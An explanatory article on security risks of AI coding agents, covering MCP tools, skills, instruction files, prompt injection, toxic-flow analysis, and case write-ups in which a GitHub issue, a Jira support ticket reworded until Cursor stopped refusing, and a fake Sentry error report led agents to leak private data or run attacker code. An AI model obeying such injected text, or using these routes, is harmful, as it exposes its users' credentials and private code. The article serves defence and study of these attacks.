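# Security risks of AI agent skills and toxic data flows in software development

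## How coding agents use tools, skills and instruction files

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop, usually with its user's permissions. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, run a command or post a comment. Well-known coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers give them bug reports and overdue upgrades, and often look only at the finished change.

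A coding agent has to read a lot of text, some of it written by strangers. It also needs access to private source code, ways to act on other systems, and usually some credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). An attacker who can steer the agent can sometimes combine ordinary tool uses to send private data off the machine or break something, a sequence that security researchers call a toxic flow. People also install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, from authors they have never met. Developers already know this risk from code libraries.

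### A bug fix, step by step

A developer might type a one-line request to a coding agent, such as "fix the bug in issue 412, where the export drops the last row." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex handles a request like this. Other coding agents follow the same basic pattern.

The agent first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the vendor's general instructions, a list of the available tools, an explanation of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the developer or the project, a note of the current folder, and finally the developer's message. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words and fragments of words, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The context window is the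 maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call to the model can hold.

The model's reply is either a message to the user, which ends the work, or a request to call a tool. The prompt gives each tool's name, a description in plain English and the parameters it accepts. The model picks a tool the way it produces any other text, by generating a tool name and arguments as a continuation of everything in the prompt. It can't run anything itself, so the agent's ordinary code carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model.

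For issue 412, the agent's first call probably fetches the report from the issue tracker. The call returns the text exactly as the person who filed the report wrote it, and on a public project that person can be anyone with an account. The next calls search the code for the export function, open the file and write a correction. The agent then runs the project's tests, which return more text, including error messages. If a test fails, the model generates another edit. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back.

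Everything the agent reads stays in the prompt, because each new prompt contains the previous one word for word. This saves OpenAI computation, but it means the stranger's bug report is still there when the model generates a command thirty calls later. The history also carries over to the developer's next request. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and nothing in Bolin's account suggests that this step sorts text by who wrote it.

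### MCP servers and tool descriptions

Codex has a few built-in tools, such as one that runs shell commands. It usually gets others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and released it as open source in November 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees it. The protocol was meant to save work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools had required up to M × N custom integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

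An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for reading a company's issue tracker or querying its database. It may run on a remote machine or on the developer's own, where it has the developer's access. The server supplies a name, description and parameters for each tool, and Codex adds these to the list containing its built-in tools. In Bolin's sample prompt, a weather-forecast tool from an MCP server is in the same list as the tool that runs commands.

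Whoever writes a server can add text to the prompt before the user has asked for anything. That text is supposed to describe a tool, but Koc, Erichsen and colleagues warn in *ClawHub Security Signals* that agents may treat it as instructions. They cite attacks that exploit this, known as tool poisoning. A server can also change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Bolin raises this as a performance problem, because the model has to process the prompt again, but it also means that the agent may use different tools from the ones a developer looked at earlier.

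Li and colleagues credit MCP with keeping a partial boundary between instructions and data, because the model calls typed operations with defined parameters. That seems fair for the requests the model sends, but the results it receives can contain any text, and results from an issue tracker are mostly free text.

### What a skill contains and when it loads

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. An agent loads the skill when it seems relevant to a task. Anthropic introduced the format on 16 October 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire.

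SKILL.md opens with a short header that names the skill and describes its purpose. The instructions follow in ordinary prose and can refer to other files in the folder. Anthropic's example is a skill for handling PDFs. Its SKILL.md covers the general procedure, forms.md covers filling in forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields from a document.

An agent with fifty skills would waste much of its context window if it loaded them all, so loading happens in stages. The standard's website, Agent Skills, calls them discovery, activation and execution:

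1. At startup the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its prompt, and nothing else.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and reads the full instructions.
3. The agent then follows the instructions, opening further files or running scripts only as the task requires.

If the user asks the agent to fill in a PDF form, the agent opens SKILL.md, finds the reference to forms.md, and reads that file too before starting. It would not open forms.md for a different PDF task.

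The model itself determines whether a skill matches the user's request, based on a description that the skill's author wrote. The request comes from the user, so Li and colleagues overstate the author's influence when they say the author controls both inputs to the choice. But an author can word the description to match as many requests as possible.

Scripts get even less scrutiny, because an agent can run one without loading its source into the context window. Anthropic correctly presents this as a gain in efficiency and consistency, but Li and colleagues identify a drawback: "The agent sees a result without seeing what produced it." OpenAI also encourages agents to run scripts. Its December 2025 instructions for Codex, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog has followed skills since their launch, direct the model to prefer running a skill's scripts to retyping long stretches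 of code. A script can therefore run on a developer's machine when neither the developer nor the model has read it.

Most skills contain no code. Koc and colleagues collected 67,453 skills from one public registry on 31 May 2026, and only about 10% included code files. Any benefit or harm from the rest comes from written instructions that an agent follows.

The header can also list the tools a skill may use, but the specification doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies it when authorizing tool use, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't.

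### Instruction files and plugins

An instruction file is a project file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads for standing guidance on how to build the project, run its tests and follow its conventions. OpenAI released the AGENTS.md format in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it by that December, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants for Open Source* (2025).

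Instruction files and skills are both mostly written instructions, and both take effect only through the agent's tools. An agent loads the instruction file at the start of every session, whatever the task, but loads the body of a skill only when a request matches it. The instruction file is usually stored in the project's repository beside the code, so anyone who can get a change accepted there can alter the guidance, as can any program with write access to the folder. Li and colleagues note that a skill can rewrite these files and so influence later sessions in which nobody uses the skill.

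"Plugin" has had two meanings. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, connected the model to web services that ran entirely on the provider's machines, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publishing it. Li and colleagues compare skills with these plugins and find that skills do worse on every security property that the format itself determines. They also explain that ChatGPT Plugins failed because writing one took programming skill and a fixed list of remote calls couldn't express a long procedure. In Claude Code, a plugin is a bundle that can contain several skills and that a developer installs as a unit. In October 2025, Willison described an early one that packaged a programmer's whole working method, from debugging to planning.

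### Where developers get skills

Other companies adopted the format within weeks. By mid-December 2025, Willison had found it in both ChatGPT and Codex, before OpenAI had said much about it. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms supported the standard by then, with 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones's *Agent Skills*, written for the foundation, traces the million to a single directory, skills.sh. These counts of listings and installations are weak evidence of how many people use skills or how many skills are good.

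Many skills sit in public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, where anyone can copy the folder. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs the skills.sh directory, which helps people find these skills and install them with one command. The directory lists public skills that people install through Vercel's tool and, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, ranks them by install counts from users who agree to share that data. Vercel's *Skills Night*, an account of an event held when the directory had about 69,000 skills, describes one skill whose instructions looked clean but whose folder held a Python file that opened the machine to remote control. Vercel brought in three security companies to audit listings, and its rankings and search results leave out skills that they flag as malicious.

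Koc and colleagues collected their 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. Two of the six authors work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and the other four for the chipmaker NVIDIA. They describe an automated check that every skill passes through before it appears in the catalog. This seems to conflict with the statement by Li and colleagues that the major marketplaces impose no mandatory security review. The difference may be partly about what counts as a review, since a language model gives ClawHub's verdict based on scanner reports, and no person has to read the skill.

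Some companies keep private collections instead. Jones describes one with hundreds of skills at the payments company Block, and another at the marketing company Brainlabs, where a person reviews each skill before colleagues' agents receive it.

In 2025, Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with every file in the skill's folder. A year later, security guidance for people who write and install skills was still on the proposed roadmap for the skills standard.

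### Whose permissions the agent uses

Unless someone restricts it, a coding agent on a laptop runs under the developer's user account, so it can open the same files and reach the same servers as the developer. Scripts inside a skill inherit the same privileges.

Such access is especially valuable on a developer's machine, which typically holds source code, often unreleased, along with SSH keys (for logging in to servers), cloud account credentials, and tokens for publishing software packages. Li and colleagues report that a malicious-skill campaign in July 2026 stole all three kinds of credential from developers' workstations and from the servers that build their software. The credentials can be more valuable than the files because they give access to other systems. For example, anyone with a publishing token can send altered code to everyone who uses the package.

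How much of this an agent can reach depends on the product and its settings. A skill used through Anthropic's Claude API runs in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, programs and network addresses it can use. In Claude Code, the same skill can run with full local privileges, although Claude Code now offers optional isolation modes. In Codex, Bolin writes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent described as sandboxed may therefore have some tools that run outside the sandbox.

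MCP has one advantage here because a server can hold the password or token itself, outside the model's context window. In June 2026, Willison quoted Sean Lynch, who called this the protocol's real value over skills. The model can't repeat a token that never entered its prompt, but it can still call the tool that uses the token, which would be enough for many attacks.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

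Prompt injection is an attack in which an attacker's text gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for example by sending a company's chatbot a message meant to override its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read. Issue 412, a web page or an error message could all contain such instructions. The indirect form is the main worry for coding agents because the person typing is normally the victim. Skills blur the distinction because an agent reads SKILL.md for instructions, so the author of a malicious skill does not need to hide them in data.

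The attack is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. The remedy, as Li and colleagues recall, is to send the command and the user's values through separate channels, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. Neither skills nor the loop as a whole has this separation. The vendor's rules, the tool descriptions, the developer's request and the stranger's bug report all become tokens in a single sequence. Vendors do label the parts; in Codex, for example, each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with system messages at the top, and tool outputs have their own type. But models learn to follow these labels in training, which doesn't guarantee that they will, and Li and colleagues note that models respond differently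 to identical attacks delivered through skills.

Developers want a coding agent to follow some of the instructions it finds in outside text, such as the steps for reproducing a bug in a bug report or the build instructions in a project's documentation. They therefore can't just tell the agent to ignore all such instructions. The model has to separate helpful instructions from hostile ones by their meaning, and an attacker may have worked hard to make the two look alike.

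Computer security calls a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Norm Hardy used the term in 1988 for a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a system folder, which also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records gave the compiler their file name as the destination for its debugging output, and the compiler overwrote them. The person who filed issue 412 likewise has no access to the developer's keys or the company's private code, but the agent that reads the issue often has access to both. An attacker could fool Hardy's compiler only through the file names it accepted, but may be able to fool a coding agent through any text in its prompt.

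## What a toxic flow is and how it is found

A confused deputy can do harm only through the authority it has, and a coding agent's authority is its set of tools. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced the term "toxic flow" for a sequence of individually harmless tool uses that an attacker can steer into leaking data or causing damage. For example, an agent can harmlessly read a bug report, read a private file, or open a pull request (a proposed change to a project, visible to everyone if the project is public). But if it does all three on a stranger's instructions, it can publish the private file. The group had already demonstrated a leak of this kind through GitHub's MCP server.

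### Leaks and damage

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, a list of the problems that the group's scanner reports, divides toxic flows into two types. A data-leak flow needs three components:

- an untrusted source, meaning a tool whose output an outsider may have written
- a tool that exposes private data, such as one that reads files on the user's machine
- a public sink, meaning a tool that can move data to a place where the attacker can read it, such as a public repository or a WhatsApp message to an arbitrary number

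A destructive flow needs only an untrusted source and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. The attacker doesn't have to read any private data or get anything back.

Both types start with an ordinary request, such as fixing issue 412, that leads the agent to read the attacker's instructions. In Invariant Labs' account of a leak, the agent then reads the private data and sends it out. The order can vary, though. If the agent has already opened a private file when it reads the attacker's instructions, the attacker needs only the sink.

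The reference defines a toxic flow as a combination of several tools, but also notes that one tool can play all three parts. It is therefore better to count tool calls than tools, since an agent with a general command tool could complete a toxic flow by calling that tool three times.

Every tool in a toxic flow may be working as its maker intended. Tool poisoning is a different problem with separate codes in the reference. The definition also requires an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents that combine several harmless tool results and infer something sensitive about the user, with nobody interfering. *AgentRaft* (2026) looks for agents that send out more data than the user meant to share. Such leaks can be serious, but they aren't toxic flows, and keeping strangers' text away from the agent wouldn't prevent them.

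### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Six weeks before Invariant Labs published its analysis, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about agents that can access private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. These three abilities are the components of a data-leak flow, and Invariant Labs treats the trifecta as one instance of a toxic flow. A developer can check for the trifecta by asking whether an agent has each ability. Identifying a toxic flow is more useful for deciding what to change, because the flow is a specific route through specific tools.

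The trifecta also leaves out destruction. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a proposal from Meta that fills it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

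Changing state means altering something that outlasts the request, such as a file, a database record or a booking. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties within one session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context window, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must be checked in some other reliable way.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works across a company's internal systems. It can reach production systems (B) and change them (C), so Meta would remove A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. People could then review and admit text the filter had blocked by mistake. Under this policy, the stranger's report in issue 412 wouldn't reach the agent until someone had reviewed it.

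An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Hostile text may still be in its prompt, but the agent cannot send anything out. For the rule to hold, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

In the Rule of Two, B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that can delete a developer's files therefore has B as well as C, whether or not it can read those files. If it also takes untrusted input, it has all three properties, and the rule does not allow the flow. An agent with only A and C would be working in something like a test environment, where Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful effect. A developer who takes B to mean only private data could mistake the first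 agent for the second and approve it.

### How it differs from taint analysis

The terms "source" and "sink" come from taint analysis, a much older way of finding flaws in code. A program marks data from outside as tainted and follows it through the software under test. SonarSource's *Security-related rules* describes the flaw as user-controlled input that reaches a sensitive function without validation. In a standard attack of this kind, text from a web form runs as a database command. Pysa, the analyser documented in Pyre's *Overview*, gives each set of sources and sinks its own warning code, much as Invariant Labs does for toxic flows.

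In an ordinary program, the code contains the route from source to sink. In a coding agent, the model creates that route at run time by choosing a tool and writing its arguments, so no line of code copies text from a bug report into a pull request. *AgentRaft* concludes that methods based on static code would probably fail here. Input validation also has no good equivalent for agents, because a program can check that a date is valid but can't easily check that a paragraph of English contains no instruction the model might follow.

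Taint analysis still works on the code inside a single MCP server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) uses it to trace requests from a tool's entry point to sensitive operations, and outside content to the tool's output. But even a server with no flaws in its code can pass a stranger's text to an agent that has other tools, and toxic flow analysis is meant to catch that problem. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) treats the source-to-sink reasoning of older tools such as FlowDroid, which looks for leaks in Android apps, as a building block for analysing skills.

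*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies taint analysis to agents whose source code declares which tools they have and when they pass work to each other. It builds a graph from these declarations and searches for routes by which prompt text could reach the arguments of a privileged tool. It found such routes in 238 of 5,399 programs (4.4%). An outsider may not be able to reach all of these routes, because their starting points include prompts and instructions in general. The study excludes finished products such as Claude Code, where users add tools after installation.

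### The analysis, step by step

Toxic flow analysis looks for dangerous routes before anyone attacks. The fullest account is Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, which also promotes the company's products. The method comes down to five steps:

1. List the tools. The inventory covers the agents, their MCP servers, the tools on each server and the outside systems that those tools reach.
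2. Label them. The labels record whether outsiders can influence what a tool returns, whether it exposes sensitive data, and whether it can send data across a trust boundary.
3. Build a graph of possible sequences. An arrow runs from one tool to another if the agent could use them in that order.
4. Search the graph for dangerous paths. For a leak, the search looks for a path that joins an untrusted source, private data and a sink.
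5. Score the paths. Snyk's factors include how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can reach and what kind of sink it has.

The model in a typical coding agent can call any tool next, so without further restrictions the graph has an arrow from every tool to every other. Wang and colleagues also can't predict which call the model will make, so they include every route that a program's structure permits. With so many arrows, the result depends mostly on the labels.

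The analysis also depends on a current inventory, so Snyk recommends repeating the analysis whenever the tools or their settings change. For instance, adding a general-purpose web tool can give an agent that had no sink a way to send data anywhere.

Invariant Labs released a preview of the method in MCP-scan, a free scanner for developers' machines. Its successor, Snyk's Agent Scan, looks for toxic flows and also examines skills. It finds the MCP servers that a developer has installed and retrieves the tool descriptions from each one. If a server runs on the developer's machine, the scanner has to start it first, and the server may be malicious. Snyk therefore advises developers to scan unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox.

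The consultancy Thoughtworks, which publishes a regular survey of software techniques, has become more confident in toxic flow analysis. In November 2025, its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* described the method as promising but still in its early stages. In a later edition, Thoughtworks called it a primary technique for examining agents and extended the advice to skills, where it had seen similar patterns. These are practitioners' recommendations, and neither entry includes measurements of how well the method works.

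### A worked example with six tools

Examining servers one at a time would miss most data-leak flows. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers and tested which of their tools could take in outside content, reach private data or send data out. They confirmed at least one of these abilities in 370 servers, but all three in only two servers. An agent is more likely to get all three from several servers installed together, or from one server added to its existing ability to read local files.

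Suppose a coding agent has the six tools below. The web tool is both a source and a sink, because a page request can carry data to whoever runs the site. The last column, explained below, shows how many dangerous tool sets, out of 32, remain if the developer removes that tool.

| Tool | Untrusted source | Private data | Public sink | Dangerous sets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | yes | | | 12 |
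| Fetch web pages | yes | | yes | 6 |
| Read a private repository | | yes | | 10 |
| Read local files | | yes | | 10 |
| Open a public pull request | | | yes | 12 |
| Run a linter (a style checker for code) | | | | 15 |

Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible sets. A set is dangerous if it contains all three elements of a data-leak flow. At least one of the two private-data tools must be on, and there are 3 ways to arrange that. If the web tool is on, it supplies both a source and a sink, so the issue reader and the pull-request tool can each be on or off, which makes 4 ways. If the web tool is off, both of those tools must be on, which adds 1 more. The linter makes no difference, so it doubles the count:

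3 × (4 + 1) × 2 = 30

Almost half of the 64 sets are dangerous. Removing the web tool leaves 32 sets, of which only 6 (3 × 1 × 2) are dangerous. Removing any other tool helps less, and removing the linter leaves the proportion unchanged.

Still, removing any one tool doesn't make this agent safe. Without the web tool, a hostile issue could still lead the agent to read a private repository and open a public pull request. To rule out every data-leak flow, the developer has to remove either both private-data tools, or the web tool and one of two others, the issue reader or the pull-request tool.

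None of the six tools does anything clearly irreversible. If the developer adds one that permanently deletes files, 64 sets contain it, and a destructive flow is possible in the 48 of those that also contain an untrusted source. Among the sets drawn from the original six tools, a leak is possible in fewer, 30 of 64, because it needs one more element than a destructive flow.

Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every combination of its tools. The number of combinations doubles with each new tool and passes a million at 20. But a developer can find out whether a data-leak flow is possible by checking only the full set, because adding a tool never removes an element of the flow. If the full set lacks a sink, so does every smaller set. The combinations matter more when a developer is deciding which tools to give up or which to allow in the same session.

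### The argument for removing one element

Willison and Meta both recommend designing agents so that an attacker can't use all the elements together. Their reasoning has five parts:

1. A model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads.
2. An attacker who gets text into the prompt can therefore sometimes determine the agent's next tool calls.
3. Filters and warnings make this less frequent, but can't guarantee that it never happens.
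4. A data-leak attack needs an untrusted source, private data and a sink.
5. Removing any one of them therefore prevents the leak, even if the model would have followed the attacker's instructions.

Much of the argument depends on filters being unreliable. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Real attackers can do better by studying what gets blocked. Willison describes work by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

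Removing an element avoids this contest because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment, provided that ordinary software enforces the removal. If the developer only tells the model not to use its web tool, security again depends on the model following instructions. The removal also has to be complete, which is easy to get wrong. In the six-tool example, a developer might delete the web tool and believe the sink is gone, although the agent can still open public pull requests.

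A coding agent is useful partly because it can read a bug report, look at private code and publish a fix. Willison advises people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta, which would rule out doing all three in one go. Meta allows the combination under supervision but concedes that a person who approves warnings without reading them provides little protection. Whether the added safety justifies the lost usefulness depends on how often models obey hostile text and how much harm an attack could do. Meta presents its rule as necessary only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

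### Three objections

A possible route does not always lead to a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains of real tools and tried each one ten times in the code editor Cursor, set to run tools automatically. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a service for cataloguing music, and the researchers suspect that there was no natural reason for the model to use them together. When they tried a more typical chain on seven models, every attempt failed on two of them. A graph that contains only tools and labels would not show these differences.

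*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a related problem in a test of 400 scenarios. Outside content influenced the agent's later actions in some scenarios but not in others. FIDES, a tracking system that treats a path from source to sink as strong evidence of influence, produced 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases, including some in which the agent reworded the content or reused it in a later session.

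The false alarms are partly a deliberate choice. An analysis run before deployment can't predict what the model will do, and leaving out a real path is usually worse than including an unlikely one. A 36% success rate is also alarming if an attacker can keep trying. But people stop reading warnings when there are too many, so the likely attacks need the highest scores. Snyk lists scoring factors but doesn't show that high-scoring paths are the ones attackers can exploit. The missed paths are harder to justify, because a developer could take a clean result as permission to run the agent unsupervised.

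Labelling tools by what they can do is less useful for coding agents. A general command tool can download a web page, read a private file and send data out, so it carries every label. Zhao and colleagues confirmed all three abilities in only two of the 12,230 tools they collected, one of which was a tool for running commands. But most coding agents come with such a tool, so the method flags nearly all of them and doesn't help a developer choose between them.

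The warning is still correct for an agent with an unrestricted shell. The method becomes more useful if the labels describe the tool as the developer has configured it. A shell in a sandbox without network access isn't a direct sink, and one that can open only the project folder exposes much less private data. A scanner that looked only at tool names and descriptions would miss these limits. The analyst has to add them by hand and check that they apply to every tool, including those on MCP servers that run outside the sandbox.

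Finally, a scanner's risk labels are judgments. The skills.sh directory's page *code-security* (2026) shows that Snyk's scanner rated a skill that helps an agent find security flaws as a medium risk. It gave this rating because the skill reads public vulnerability reports and uses them to decide what to fix. Strangers contribute to those reports, so the label is defensible. But a security skill that ignored the reports would be much less useful, and an attacker might find it hard to get anything into a well-run database of them.

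Zhao and colleagues measured some of this uncertainty. They had a language model label tools from their descriptions, and three people checked the results. About 85% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it assigned 98% of the labels it should have. Agreement among the reviewers was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging by their descriptions, 5,666 tools appeared to have a risky ability, but the researchers could confirm only 1,062 by running them. Many of the others may still be risky, since about 30% of the servers required accounts the researchers couldn't get.

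Errors of this size are tolerable in a cautious first pass. Analysts can also base more of the labels on code. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) marks a tool as a sink if its code sends requests over the network, and uses a language model to judge how sensitive the data is. This division seems sensible, because the code shows whether a tool sends requests but not whether a customer list is confidential.

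### Hard cases

A private repository that accepts outside contributions is both private data and an untrusted source. The first label depends on who can read the repository, and the second on who can write to it. A company might keep its code secret and still let contractors submit changes, or copy customers' complaints into the issue tracker. In the six-tool example, adding the source label to the private repository raises the number of dangerous sets from 30 to 34. More importantly, removing the web tool and the issue reader no longer makes the agent safe, because it could find hostile text in the private repository and publish the surrounding code in a public pull request.

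Memory files are a risk because they outlast a session. Some agents save notes and read them at the start of later work. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how an attacker's text could get the personal assistant OpenClaw to alter its memory files, so that the bad behaviour continues after a restart. For example, a coding agent might read a web page on Monday and save a note about it. On Tuesday it starts with an empty context window, reads the note and works on private code with permission to publish. The note may contain hostile instructions from the web page, even though Tuesday's session, viewed alone, seems to have only B and C of Meta's properties.

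The definition covers this if the analysis treats the memory file as an untrusted source. But most sessions involve some outside text, so nearly every note would soon be labeled untrusted. A narrower remedy is to stop the agent from writing to memory once it has read untrusted text, though the agent then can't remember what it learned from a bug report. Systems that track labels while the agent runs could distinguish individual notes, if the labels persist between sessions.

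Two agents that share a folder can complete a toxic flow even if neither could do so alone. For example, one agent may have the issue reader and the web tool, while the other has the private repository and the pull-request tool, so neither has all three elements. But if the first agent saves a stranger's text in the shared folder, the second may read it, follow the instructions in it and publish the private code. Wang and colleagues' graph can represent this flow because it includes shared storage as a point between the agents. *SafeFlow* (2026) tests a defence for groups of agents and finds that removing its tracking of labels from step to step weakens it more than removing any other part. Without that tracking, later checks receive a series of plausible actions but no record of how they are connected.

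Making the folder one-way doesn't solve the problem. If text can pass only from the research agent to the agent with the private code, the attack above still works. If text can pass only in the other direction, private code may end up in the folder, where the research agent can read it and send it out through the web tool. Analysts therefore have to treat agents that share storage as one system with all their tools, unless something reliably checks what passes between them.

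## Attacks through issues, error reports and project files

A stranger's text can reach a developer's agent much more directly than through a shared folder. Between May 2025 and July 2026, security companies demonstrated attacks that started with public issues, customer-support tickets, fake error reports and pull requests. In each attack, the agent fetched the attacker's text while carrying out an ordinary request from the developer. Hostile text can also come in project files that an agent treats as guidance or settings. In that case, opening the project folder may be enough to trigger the attack.

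### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and change the repositories that its user can reach. For the demonstration in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the researchers connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Their demo account had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private repositories with personal projects and details about the account's owner. The attack had five steps:

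1. The attacker filed an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user can.
2. The owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and followed the instructions in it.
4. It read data from the owner's private repositories.
5. It put what it had found into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. The issue was the untrusted source, the private repositories held the private data, and the pull request was the sink. One server supplied all three, so a developer could create a complete data-leak flow just by installing that popular add-on.

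Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have refused to let the agent open the pull request. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* makes the same point, but adds that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Invariant Labs gives no figure for this, but it seems likely because an agent working through a list of issues repeatedly asks for much the same permissions.

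Invariant Labs calls the problem a critical vulnerability but writes that it is not a flaw in the server's code. These statements are compatible if the vulnerability lies in the combination of agent, server and permissions. The server received valid requests from an agent that held the owner's credentials, and it could not distinguish requests prompted by the owner from those prompted by a stranger. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching the server. It also doubts that better-aligned models will solve it, since a relatively simple injection worked on a model with extensive safety training.

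Invariant Labs' main remedy is to limit which repositories the agent can reach. An access token can cover only the repository the agent is working on, but Invariant Labs finds such tokens too rigid. It proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, that allows an agent to use only one repository per session. Either measure would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the agent had to move from the public repository to a private one. But under the rule, a developer who needs to change a library and an application that uses it, kept in separate repositories, would have to split the work into two sessions. The rule also does not protect a private repository that accepts text from outsiders.

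In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan is free and covers data going in both directions. GitHub presents it as protection against injected instructions, and it should stop many leaks of credentials. It probably wouldn't have stopped this leak, which exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad, because the scan looks for credentials.

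### A support ticket in Cursor

An attacker may not even need an account on the issue tracker. Many companies track their work in Jira, and some automatically copy customers' messages into it from Zendesk, a customer-support system. An email to the support address then becomes a Jira ticket, which a developer may later ask an agent to handle.

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, Marina Simakov describes two tests of this route with Cursor connected to Jira through an MCP server. The first targeted a token stored in the project's repository, with Cursor in auto-run mode, which lets it act without asking for approval. Cursor refused the first malicious ticket, noting in its reasoning that it should not search for and expose sensitive data. After Simakov reworded the ticket, Cursor found and leaked the token. She names two possible sinks: a web request to the attacker's site, and a comment on the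 ticket, which Jira may copy back to the customer-support system.

For the second test, Simakov put dummy cloud credentials on her machine, outside the repository. She had turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, but it didn't prevent Cursor from reading external files. Cursor rejected several tickets before one led it to find the credentials and prepare to send them to an outside site. Simakov had turned auto-run off as a precaution, so nothing left the machine. The first test gives good reason to think that Cursor would have sent the credentials with auto-run on.

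Cursor's refusals show that the model's training offered some protection. An attacker can keep sending tickets, however, and needs only one to work.

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) analyses the case as a toxic flow. The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little the victim has to do. The victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, but in Simakov's tests the developer did have to ask Cursor for help with the ticket.

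Zenity Labs reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor's team replied that it was a known issue. The team advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also recommended listing sensitive files in .cursorignore, a settings file for specifying which files Cursor should not access.

Reviewing the Jira server would not have prevented this attack, because the malicious text was in a ticket, not in the server itself. Restricting Cursor to trusted content would have worked, but a company whose customers can create tickets would have to filter those tickets or disconnect Cursor from Jira. Zenity Labs also recommends .cursorignore, but only as a best-effort measure.

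### A fake error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Web pages that use it contain a key so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. The key is public by design and doesn't allow anyone to read the project's data, but anyone who copies it can report an error that never happened.

This was safe enough when only people read the reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described "agentjacking", the company's name for an attack on agents that read them. Tenet submitted a fake error containing advice formatted like Sentry's own. When a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and followed the advice by running a software package that Tenet controlled.

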